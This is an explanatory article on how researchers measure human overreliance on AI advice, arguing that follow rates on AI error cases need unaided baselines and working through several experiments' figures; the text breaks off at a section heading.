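# Choosing test cases so that following wrong AI advice counts as overreliance

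## Why is accepting a wrong AI answer not enough to show overreliance?

Overreliance on AI means, roughly, relying on an AI system more than its reliability warrants. A doctor who accepts a mistaken diagnosis from an AI may be overrelying, and so may a programmer who accepts code with a security flaw. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study the problem by running experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong and counting how often people accept its wrong answers. People would make some of the same mistakes without the AI, so what this count shows depends heavily on which cases the AI gets wrong.

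In the standard experiment, a participant sees a case whose answer the researchers already know, such as an X-ray or a hotel review that may be fake. An AI system gives its advice, and the participant then gives a final answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this set-up to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" before deciding how to use the advice. Studies with an AI as the advisor became much more common around 2020. Most of them use systems that pick one label from a fixed list, so the advice is either right or wrong, and the final answer either matches it or doesn't. An error case is a case on which the AI's advice is wrong. The follow rate is the share of final answers on error cases that match the AI's wrong answer.

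Much of the field measures overreliance only by how often people follow wrong AI advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the typical definition as accepting incorrect AI output, or delegating a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues give nearly the same definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, also defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. Thirteen of the experiments report a measure called overreliance. Of the 22 experiments, ten judge reliance only by whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten follow Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in also considering what the person answered before seeing the advice.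 The remaining two examine how far the technology dominates the person using it.

By the reviewers' count, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide before they saw the advice, at least in part of the study. If that count is right, most of the studies that take the traditional view had first answers they could use, so a lack of data does not explain why the view is popular.

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate their definition with a programmer who accepts insecure code "even if they have the information or expertise to act differently". The follow rate doesn't measure whether people had that information or expertise. They also concede that counting acceptances cannot separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgment happened to agree with it.

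### Two cases with the same follow rate

Take two error cases and a hundred people. On each case 70 of the hundred end on the AI's wrong answer, so the follow rate is 70% both times. Now suppose the researchers also know what a comparable hundred people answer with no AI in sight. On the first case 5 of them give the very answer that the AI gives. On the second, 65 do. This share is the unaided match rate, and taking it away from the follow rate leaves the net movement that the advice produced:

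- First case: 70 − 5 = 65 people.
- Second case: 70 − 65 = 5 people.

In an experiment built from cases like the second, people would accept wrong advice 70% of the time, but the AI's advice would have had almost no effect on their answers.

The net change doesn't show how many people moved towards the AI's answer, because wrong advice can also move people away from it. Someone about to make the same mistake may see it spelled out and reconsider. In the second case, all 35 people who would not have given the AI's answer might have switched to it while 30 others switched away, and the totals would be the same. So the number who switched to the AI's answer is between 5 and 35. In the first case it is between 65 and 70, because at most 5 people had the AI's answer to abandon. A low unaided match rate therefore leaves more room for the advice to change answers and gives a more precise estimate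 of how many people it won over.

### What can happen to one person

When the AI is wrong, judging whether a person overrelied on it requires comparing the answer they gave after seeing its advice with the answer they would have given without it. Researchers can't observe both answers from the same person without one affecting the other. They either estimate the unaided answer from a separate group that works without the AI or ask each person for an answer before showing the advice, but both methods have drawbacks.

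| Answer without the AI | Final answer after wrong advice | Adds to the follow rate? | Did the advice change the answer? | Caused error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | No | No |
| Right | Wrong, the AI's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong, the AI's answer | The same wrong answer | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong, a different answer | Wrong, the AI's answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | No | Yes | No |

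A caused error is a wrong final answer from a person who would have been right without the advice. Three of the five rows add to the follow rate, and only one of those is a caused error. (Rarer outcomes exist as well. A person who was right may get muddled by the advice and land on some third answer, which is a caused error that the follow rate misses.)

If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a price is "reasonable" or "overpriced", and the AI picks the wrong one, people are right exactly when they disagree with the AI. The unaided match rate is therefore 100% minus unaided accuracy, the share of people who get the case right alone.

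This no longer holds when a question has more options. Suppose that out of 100 people answering a four-option question, 40 would be right on their own, 20 would make the same mistake as the AI, and 40 would choose one of the other two wrong answers. Eighty people disagree with the AI, but only 40 of them are right. If 20 of those who were already wrong switch to the AI's answer, the follow rate rises by 20 points but the number of wrong answers stays the same. A researcher who assumes that everyone who initially disagreed with the AI was right will count those 20 switches as harm.

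The usual way of coding results hides whether a person switched to the AI's wrong answer or already held it. Raees and Papangelis code each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so everyone who is wrong both before and after wrong advice falls on a single line, whichever wrong answer they began with. The traditional view labels that line over-reliance, while the view from Schemmer and colleagues excludes it as not applicable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how lopsided data affect reliance, excludes such cases because when the first answer and the advice coincide, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. That reasoning covers everyone on the line only if the task has two options, and therefore one wrong answer. When there are more options, some people on the line may have traded one wrong answer for the AI's, which is a visible response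 to the advice.

A person and an AI may reach the same wrong answer on their own. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) treats the chance of this as negligible when there are many options. Its example is an image task with 1,000 classes, a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time, with the errors of both spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. If the two err independently, they pick the same wrong class about 0.02% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 999). The paper gives a smaller figure because it covers only one particular wrong class. These low figures depend on the even spread, but wrong answers are rarely equally likely. For example, people and AI may both mistake a bird for a species it closely resembles. If both always chose the same lookalike when they erred, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number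 of options alone how often a person and an AI would reach the same wrong answer on their own.

### Agreement, caused error and unwise deference

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean agreeing with wrong advice, making an error because of the advice, or deferring when that was unwise given what the person could know. Much of the confusion in this literature arises because researchers measure one of these and then discuss another.

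*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people follow an AI when it is wrong, which it calls "detrimental adherence". In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or overpriced. They got advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used each car's photographs and technical specifications. Each person judged 16 listings, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations. People who saw only the verdict, with no explanation, followed wrong advice 56.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for people who saw the verdict, the separate conclusions and the explanations.

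The experiment recorded no unaided answers. All four groups had the AI, the advice stood beside the listing from the start, and each person answered once. So there is no baseline for the 56.2%. If half of these buyers would have misjudged the same listings alone, the advice led a net 6 in 100 to the wrong answer. If a fifth would have, it led 36 in 100. If 60% would have, people did slightly better with the wrong advice than without it. The paper also says the AI was more likely to be right than the average participant, but the participants' accuracy, 61.8% to 66.9% depending on the group, was likewise measured only in people who had seen the advice.

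Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. Mishra and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the rate at which people would match the AI's wrong answers unaided should be about the same in each group, and subtracting one group's follow rate from another's cancels it out. People shown the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%, p = .040), although a broader test across all four groups found no detectable difference on error cases (p = .218). A design like this can show that people agree with wrong advice more under one display than another, but not how much of the agreement under either display is due to the AI.

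One of the study's side results hints at why it also needed to measure how accurate people are without AI advice. People overrode wrong advice more often on listings where the photograph-based and specification-based verdicts conflicted. Even participants who never saw the separate verdicts, and so couldn't react to the conflict, overrode wrong advice 46.2% of the time on these listings and 37.5% on the others. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the conflicting listings may have been easier to recognise as problematic. That is in effect a guess about unaided accuracy, and the evidence for it is thin because there were only eight wrong-advice listings of each kind. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct final answer did vary a good deal between listings and hardly at all between people, though some of the variation between listings must reflect whether the AI was right.

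Other studies count an error as overreliance only if the AI advice caused it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* requires that a person first answers correctly, then receives wrong advice and changes their mind. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams of people answered questions with AI help, likewise counts only cases where people were right and then adopted a wrong AI answer. Its teams were misled 1.7% of the times they were right at first, and this rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The 1.7% can't be compared with the 56.2% from the used-car study to judge which participants were more gullible, because the two percentages have different numerators and denominators.

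The idea of a caused error does not depend on collecting first answers. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that narrow a person's options to a shortlist. They count it as harm when someone who would have succeeded alone fails with the system. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so estimating how often this happens using only unaided answers requires an assumption, which they call natural but unverifiable.

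Even the review of measures by Raees and Papangelis uses the term in both senses. The text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in the appendix counts correct first answers that became wrong because of the advice. It divides that count by all decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, including those on which the AI was right. If 20 people disagree with wrong advice and 10 of them switch to it, the formula gives 50%. Adding 20 disagreements with correct advice lowers the result to 25%, although people's responses to the wrong advice haven't changed.

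Whether a person was unwise to defer to an AI depends on their decision to trust it, not on how things turned out. Fok and Weld call the usual definition of overreliance "outcome-graded" and object that it relies on hindsight. Two loan applications may look identical and get identical advice, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though no one could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which a person should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, they have behaved sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong.

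Reasonable deference here means accepting advice when, based on what the person could know, the AI was more likely to be right than they were. People disagree about whether this still excuses someone who could easily have solved the case themselves, but reasonable deference can clearly still lead to an error that the advice caused. If the first of the two cases above had only two options, at least 65 people answered wrongly because of the advice when they would otherwise have been right, and all of them may have had excellent grounds for trusting the AI. Deference can also be unreasonable without causing an error. Someone who accepted the advice on the second case without reading the case may have deferred unwisely but would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

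## What does a group working without the AI show?

The used-car study lacked a no-aid baseline, meaning answers to the same or equivalent cases from people who get no AI advice. Researchers can collect one from a separate group, from a block of trials that the same people do alone, or from single unaided trials mixed in with the aided ones. In each design, the difference between aided and unaided scores measures the effect of the AI only if people working with and without it are otherwise comparable. Practice, tiredness or differences in ability can undermine that comparison.

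### Separate groups, blocks and single trials

Assigning people at random to work with or without an AI takes care of most of these problems, since the two groups should then be about equally able and equally practised. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran an early experiment with two groups, comparing students who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. (The 80 students in two groups match the account in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).)

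Each student flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their plane passed a marked point on a map. A session contained 100 of these events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

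On the six events that the aid missed, students who had the aid failed to respond 2.44 times on average, compared with 0.18 times for students without it. Those without it caught 97% of these events, so ordinary inattention explains very few of the misses. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of 6 works out to 59%.) However, the comparison measures the effect of a whole session with the aid, not just of its failure on one event. By the time students missed something, they had usually watched the aid get many other events right, and they may have stopped checking the gauges.

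Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions 3.92 times out of 6. Skitka gives no baseline for this, because nobody can follow an aid they don't have. But students without the aid can still press the wrong button, and the share who press the one the aid would have recommended is an unaided match rate. That rate was probably close to zero, since reliable gauges were in view.

The published totals don't settle the question, because the unaided group seems to have received full marks on these six events automatically. The group got 83.68 events right overall, including 71.85 of the 88 ordinary ones, which leaves 11.83 of the 12 on which the aid failed. Subtracting the 5.82 missed events they caught leaves 6.01 out of 6, allowing for rounding, although the same students got only 82% of the ordinary events right.

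Skitka and colleagues write in their 1999 abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it. The NASA report's figures show this for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better (88.67 versus 83.68).

Having the same people work both alone and with the AI removes differences in ability, but the order of the conditions can affect the results. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 adults a simulated military task. On each trial, people had ten seconds to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and pick a friendly artillery unit to engage it. They did 50 trials alone, then 50 with advice that was always right, then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time, so the last block had 40 trials with wrong advice. To study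 genetic differences, the researchers had recruited two groups of 50 with different variants of a gene for an enzyme that affects dopamine levels in the brain.

| Correct decisions | Alone | Right advice (last block) | Wrong advice (last block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enzyme group | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| High-enzyme group | 82.5% | 90.6% | 75.4% |

Parasuraman and colleagues measure bias by the drop in accuracy from right-advice trials to wrong-advice trials, which was 15.2 points in the high-enzyme group and 4.3 in the low-enzyme group. Compared with unaided trials, right advice raised the high-enzyme group's accuracy by 8.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1, so about half of the apparent bias is the benefit of right advice. The low-enzyme group, whose bias Parasuraman and colleagues describe as reduced, did 2.6 points better with wrong advice than alone, so on these figures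 wrong advice did it no net harm.

The 2.6 points may be misleading because everyone did the trials in the same order. Participants had done at least 120 trials, including practice, before they saw any wrong advice, and had probably improved by then. The aided trials also had a button that showed the distances between the recommended units. When the advice was wrong, the low-enzyme group pressed it more than twice as often as the other group. The practice and the button could both hide a real loss, and the true loss in the high-enzyme group may be larger than 7.1 points for the same reasons. Researchers can have half the participants start with the AI, which spreads the practice evenly between aided and unaided trials, but habits people pick up with the AI may carry over to their unaided trials. Some medical studies leave weeks between the two sessions.

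Researchers can also mix unaided trials in with the aided ones, as Shaw and Nave (2026) did in two of the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. A chatbot was available on six of the questions and missing from one, which the researchers placed at random. Random placement spreads practice and tiredness across aided and unaided trials, and people answer the unaided question under the same time limit or incentives as the others. The main drawback is that each person gives only one unaided answer, which is enough to estimate a group's average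 but too little to judge an individual reliably. People who have got used to asking the chatbot may also try less hard, or harder, when it disappears.

This baseline affects how to interpret the main result of Shaw and Nave's third experiment. About half the participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted a faulty chatbot, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce uncritical reliance. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy on the unaided question, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy with the faulty chatbot was lower than unaided accuracy by 11.7 points without payment and feedback (42.4 − 30.7) and by 18.7 points with them (64.2 − 45.5). Each person gave only one unaided answer, so the margin of error is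 wide and the two losses could easily be the same size. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback made the loss smaller, even though people who received them rejected wrong answers about twice as often.

### How many people did the wrong advice harm?

Let *p* be the unaided accuracy on a set of error cases, and let *a* be the accuracy of comparable people who see the AI's wrong advice. Each person belongs in one of four boxes, depending on how they would answer in the two situations:

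| | Right after wrong advice | Wrong after wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | Unaffected | Harmed | *p* |
| Wrong alone | Helped | Wrong either way | 1 − *p* |
| Total | *a* | 1 − *a* | 1 |

The "harmed" box contains the caused errors. Two separate groups reveal the totals at the edges of this table but none of the four boxes inside it. Since *p* is unaffected plus harmed, and *a* is unaffected plus helped, subtracting one from the other gives

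*p* − *a* = share harmed − share helped.

So the drop in accuracy is a net figure, but the totals do set limits:

- The share harmed is at least *p* − *a*, because the share helped can't be negative. If *p* − *a* is itself negative, the lower limit is zero.
- The share harmed is at most *p*, because only people who are right alone can be harmed. It is also at most 1 − *a*, because everyone who was harmed ends up wrong. The smaller of these two is the upper limit.

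When *p* is at least as large as *a*, the gap between the limits is the smaller of *a* and 1 − *p*. When *p* is smaller than *a*, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is at most 1 − *a*, which is less than 1 − *p*. The gap is therefore never more than 1 − *p*, the share of people who get the case wrong alone. Wrong advice could help only these people, and only such help can offset harm in the net figure. This is the formal reason for testing people on cases that they usually get right.

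Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50 in one experiment and from 0.98 to 0.68 in another, a drop of 30 points in each. In the first, the share of people harmed could be anything from 0.30 to 0.50, because up to 20 people in 100 may have gone from wrong to right. In the second, it is between 0.30 and 0.32, because at most 2 in 100 could have done so.

The same sums work for the experiments described so far and for Shaw and Nave's first one, which had a separate unaided group.

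| Experiment | Right alone | Right when the AI failed | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, events the aid missed | 97% | 59% | 38% | 41% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, high-enzyme group | 82.5% | 75.4% | 7% | 25% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, low-enzyme group | 83.9% | 86.5% | 0% | 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14% | 46% |

In the low-enzyme group, wrong advice may have led to errors on as many as 14% of trials, even though average accuracy went up. These limits don't account for sampling error or any bias from the fixed order of trials. Researchers who have results for each case can usually narrow the range somewhat by calculating the limits for each case and averaging them, because cases where the advice helped then no longer cancel out cases where it did harm.

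### An optional chatbot and a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave's first experiment has the widest range in the table because people found the questions hard. In it, 121 people answered the seven puzzles alone, and 238 answered them with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. People could choose whether to consult it.

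The group without the AI got 45.8% of the questions right. The group with the AI got 71.0% right on trials with an accurate chatbot and 31.5% on trials with a faulty one. On the faulty trials, people opened the chat 52.8% of the time, and when they had opened it they gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. The last figure sounds alarming, but it counts only the trials on which people chose to ask. Over all faulty trials:

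- People followed a wrong answer on 0.528 × 0.798 = 42.1% of trials.
- Accuracy fell by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points.
- 14.3 ÷ 42.1 = 0.34.

So roughly a third of the wrong answers people took from the chatbot replaced a right answer, and the rest went to people who would have got the question wrong anyway.

This calculation assumes that the faulty chatbot helped nobody. If it did help some people, for example because seeing the tempting answer written out made them suspicious of it, then more than 14.3 in 100 must have been harmed to produce the same net loss. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, it can have helped only those who opened it and rejected its answer, which happened on 20.2% of the opened trials, or 10.7% of all faulty trials. Even if every one of them would have been wrong alone and ended up right, the share harmed would be 25%, and about 59% of followed answers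 would have replaced a right one. So that fraction is between a third and three fifths, and probably nearer the low end, since some of those who rejected the chatbot's answer would have solved the puzzle anyway.

The one-third figure could instead be too high, because someone may resist the chatbot's answer but give a different wrong one. Across the three experiments, this happened in 7.1% of trials in which people consulted a faulty chatbot. If the rate was the same in the first experiment, and all of these people would have been right alone, the figure would fall to about a quarter.

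The calculation also assumes that people who didn't open the chat did as well as they would have done without it, which looks reasonable. For overall accuracy to reach 31.5%, they must have been right at least 44% of the time, which is close to the unaided group's 45.8%. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave compared the accuracy of people who used the chatbot once or never with accuracy on the unaided questions, and found no detectable difference. This gives the assumption only limited support, because the untimed comparison is compatible with rare users having anywhere from slightly lower to twice the odds of a right answer (95% interval 0.83 to 2.03), and because people who rarely ask for help may be better or worse at puzzles than everyone else.

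Accuracy should be compared across all the trials in both groups, because chance decided who had the chat window but people decided for themselves when to open it. They presumably asked more often when they were stuck, and they would have done worse than average on those questions without any chatbot. Comparing only the trials on which they opened the chat with the unaided group's 45.8% would therefore be misleading. The 14.3-point loss across all trials is diluted by the 47% on which nobody saw the wrong answer. If all the harm came from opened trials, the loss on those was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

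The choice of puzzles is the main reason so many followed answers made no difference. The faulty chatbot gave the same wrong answer that the test is designed to tempt people into. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and on a test like this many of those will have been that same mistake. Some people in the AI group will also have given the chatbot's wrong answer without opening the chat, so a follow rate that counted all matching answers would be higher than 42% and be an even weaker measure of overreliance.

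Shaw and Nave count each wrong answer that people took from the chatbot as "cognitive surrender", meaning that they adopted the answer without scrutinising it. Across three experiments, they counted surrender on 73.2% of the trials in which people consulted a faulty chatbot. A person who would have failed the puzzle anyway may well have surrendered in this sense, so the arithmetic doesn't refute the claim about how people were thinking, but it does mean that 73.2% isn't an estimate of how many errors the chatbot caused.

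### When people can answer "I don't know"

People can't be sorted into only right and wrong when they are allowed to decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. With access to the AI, correct answers fell from 27% to 9%, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

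The 27% and the 9% could be shares of all the questions or shares of the questions that people chose to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their abstract that people with AI "answered more questions but were correct about a third as often", which fits both. The two readings give different results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of all questions: without AI | 27 | 29 | 44 |
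| Shares of all questions: with AI | 9 | 88 | 3 |
| Shares of answered questions: without AI | 15 | 41 | 44 |
| Shares of answered questions: with AI | 9 | 88 | 3 |

The number of errors the AI caused depends heavily on which reading is correct. On the first reading, at least 18 of the 27 right answers were lost, and at most 3 of those could have become "I don't know", so between 15 and 27 answers in 100 changed from right to wrong. On the second reading, between 3 and 15 in 100 did.

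The change in "I don't know" answers is much clearer. At least 41 of the 44 abstentions disappeared, and at most 9 of these can have become right answers, since only 9 answers were right in total. So on either reading, at least 32 abstentions per 100 questions became wrong answers. That is more than the number of caused errors, which can't have exceeded 27 per 100 on the first reading or 15 on the second.

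Yet the usual ways of scoring would miss or distort it. If researchers count "I don't know" as not correct, a person who goes from "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer gets the same score both times. If they leave abstentions out, accuracy on the first reading falls from 48% (27 of 56) to 9% (9 of 97), but the two figures cover different questions, because people working alone answered the ones they thought they knew, while people with the AI answered nearly everything. Part of the fall comes from people with the AI attempting questions they would otherwise have skipped.

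These people also don't fit the definition of a caused error, because they wouldn't have been right without the advice. They would have known that they didn't know the answer, which is often nearly as useful as being right. An unsure doctor can order another test, which a wrongly confident doctor probably won't do. How much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention depends on the setting, so it makes sense to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and let readers apply their own weights. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, people without the AI would score −2 per 100 questions on the first reading and −26 on the second. People with the AI would score about −80 on both.

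When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often. They still abstained far less than people who had no AI. This suggests that people with the AI abstained less partly because they didn't care much about being wrong, though that apparently doesn't explain most of the difference.

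The experiments are less suited to measuring errors caused by the AI's advice, because people knew few of the answers to begin with. Picking questions that an AI gets wrong doesn't guarantee that people get them right, and finding questions that meet both conditions takes separate work.

### Estimating acceptance from a control group

Some researchers use an unaided group to measure not only a drop in accuracy but also how often people adopt advice they would otherwise have disagreed with. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) needed this rate for ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, which compares AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. In six datasets, the same people had answered with and without the AI, so the researchers could see who had changed their answer. In the other four, different people had worked with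 and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer the rate from the difference between the groups.

For each case, they take the share of the unaided group who disagreed with the AI as the room for change. Then they work out how far the advised group moved towards the AI's answer, and divide the movement by the room. With *m* for the unaided match rate and *f* for the follow rate, this is

acceptance = (*f* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

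The two earlier cases both had a follow rate of 70%, but acceptance is 68% (65 ÷ 95) in the case with an unaided match rate of 5% and 14% (5 ÷ 35) in the case with a rate of 65%. On an error case with two options, everyone who disagrees with the AI is right, so the formula becomes (*p* − *a*) ÷ *p*, the net loss as a share of the answers that were right without the AI. The formula therefore relies on the familiar assumption that wrong advice pushes nobody towards the right answer. Berger and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their model of how people take advice, in which people whose own answer agrees with the AI's don't change their minds.

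Sometimes the advised group agrees with the AI less often than the unaided group, which makes the acceptance rate negative. Berger and colleagues set these values to zero because they treat moving away from the advice as rejecting it. They also enter zero when the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI, since that leaves no room for change. They do the same for ratios above 1, but these can't occur if movement towards the AI counts as positive, because *f* can't be more than 1. They then average over cases, separately for right and wrong advice.

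Setting negative acceptance values to zero raises the average. If acceptance is 0.4 on one case and −0.4 on another, the average is 0, but after zeroing it is 0.2. This happens whether the −0.4 reflects a real reaction against the advice or just happens to come from a few sceptical people. The rule for unanimous cases lowers the average, because it counts a case as zero when everyone already agreed with the AI. Such a case contains no information about acceptance, so it would be better to leave it out.

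The upward push can be large when few people judge each case. In one of the four datasets, five people without the AI judged whether each hotel review was fake, and their accuracy was 51%, hardly better than guessing. In a hypothetical dataset like this, the advice has no effect, and everyone in both groups has an even chance of matching the AI on every review. With five people per group, the advised group will agree with the AI more often on some reviews and less often on others by luck alone. After zeroing, the expected acceptance rate is 19%, even though nobody has accepted any advice. With 90 people per group, about the size of the groups in Berger and colleagues' beer-review and book-review datasets, the expected rate is 5% or 6%.

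Keeping the negative values doesn't solve the problem when the groups are this small. If four of the five unaided people already agree with the AI and none of the advised people do, the formula gives −4, and a few values like that can outweigh the rest. In the imaginary hotel-review data, the expected average with the negatives kept is −19%. A better method is to divide the total movement across all the error cases by the total room for change. With no real effect and many cases, the result is close to zero, as it should be.

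Berger and colleagues' averages across all ten datasets suggest that their acceptance rates may be somewhat high. The AI was wrong on 23% of cases. On 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and people disagreed with it, so people alone must have been right on roughly 57% of the cases the AI got wrong. On those cases, people with advice were about 5 points less accurate than people without it, and 5 points out of 57 is a loss of about 9% of the right answers. But Berger and colleagues report that when the AI wrongly disagreed with people, they kept their right answer only 80% of the time, a loss of 20%.

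Zeroing is only one possible explanation for the gap. Most of the datasets compare two answers from the same person, and people asked the same question twice sometimes change their answer at random. Some people may also have moved from the AI's wrong answer to the right one, which reduces the net loss without reducing the number who gave in. The averages also don't all weight cases and people in the same way, so the 9% is a rough figure. Berger and colleagues' main finding was that independent judgments with a tie-breaker were more accurate than advice in all ten datasets. None of these problems affect that finding, because they calculated it directly from the share of right answers.

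## How do researchers find AI errors that people would catch on their own?

Experiments measure the harm from wrong advice most precisely on cases that people usually get right alone, so researchers need a supply of AI errors that people would not have made themselves. A careful search has five steps:

1. Collect cases on which the AI's answer is wrong.
2. Ask people to answer those cases without seeing the AI's answer.
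3. Drop the cases on which people tend to make the AI's mistake.
4. Keep the rest, or a selection of them that covers the range of difficulty the experiment needs.
5. Collect unaided answers again from the participants in the main experiment, and use those in the analysis.

Any collection of apparent AI errors is likely to include cases where the AI is right and the answer key is wrong. These cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors than of the whole dataset. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 416 people and two AI models on tasks related to overseeing AI systems, using only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was marked wrong on about 35% of the cases. If exactly 10% of the labels were wrong, and Sonnet was right on all of those cases, then 10 of the 35 percentage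 points would be labelling mistakes rather than AI errors. Unaided answers help to expose such mistakes, because people who know the right answer will give the same answer as the AI instead of the one in the key.

### Thirty biographies and twelve volunteers

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, followed all five steps. They studied whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, and whether this depends on how difficult the case is. Participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a simple statistical model that used the words in a biography but ignored their order. It classified 89% of its test biographies correctly.

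The researchers hand-picked 30 biographies that the model got wrong, one for each combination of profession, gender and difficulty (easy, medium or hard, by their own judgment). Twelve volunteers then labelled all 30 without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers dropped the 11 biographies on which the volunteers' most common answer was the AI's wrong answer. They kept 14 of the remaining 19, aiming to balance difficulty, profession and gender. They stopped at 14 to keep the experiment short, because they suspected that long studies encourage overreliance.

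That suspicion came from an earlier experiment that used the same kind of biographies without such screening. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance. Their 47 participants worked through 50 biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction per block. In three of the four experimental groups, agreement with wrong predictions rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block. The blocks were in random order, so the rate at which people would have made the AI's mistakes on their own should have been about the same at every stage. This makes the rise easier to interpret than the overall level of agreement. But fatigue may also have contributed to the rise, since tired people may make the same mistakes more often on their own.

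In the 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed with each other. Let *a* be the share of people who choose the most common answer to a case without the AI. With five options, *a* can't be lower than 0.2, so they define the difficulty of a case as

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The right answer doesn't appear in the formula. A biography that 90% of people get wrong in the same way therefore scores as easy as one that 90% get right, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their screening doesn't remove this problem, because it drops a biography only when the most common answer is the AI's. Four imaginary cases show what can happen:

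| Right | The AI's mistake | Other answers | Difficulty score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.125 | Kept |
| 5% | 5% | 90%, all the same | 0.125 | Kept |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.75 | Kept |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.125 | Dropped |

One of the 14 biographies may be an example of the second row. It describes a professor emerita of psychology and computer science who left her university to teach dharma full-time. The dataset labels her a teacher, and the AI said psychologist. The biography's difficulty score of 0.428 means that 66% of unaided participants agreed on one answer, which may well have been "professor". Researchers can still use a case like this to see how many people switch to the AI's answer, since few would have given it on their own. But they won't find many errors caused by the AI, because few people would have answered correctly without it.

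### What 200 people did with the advice

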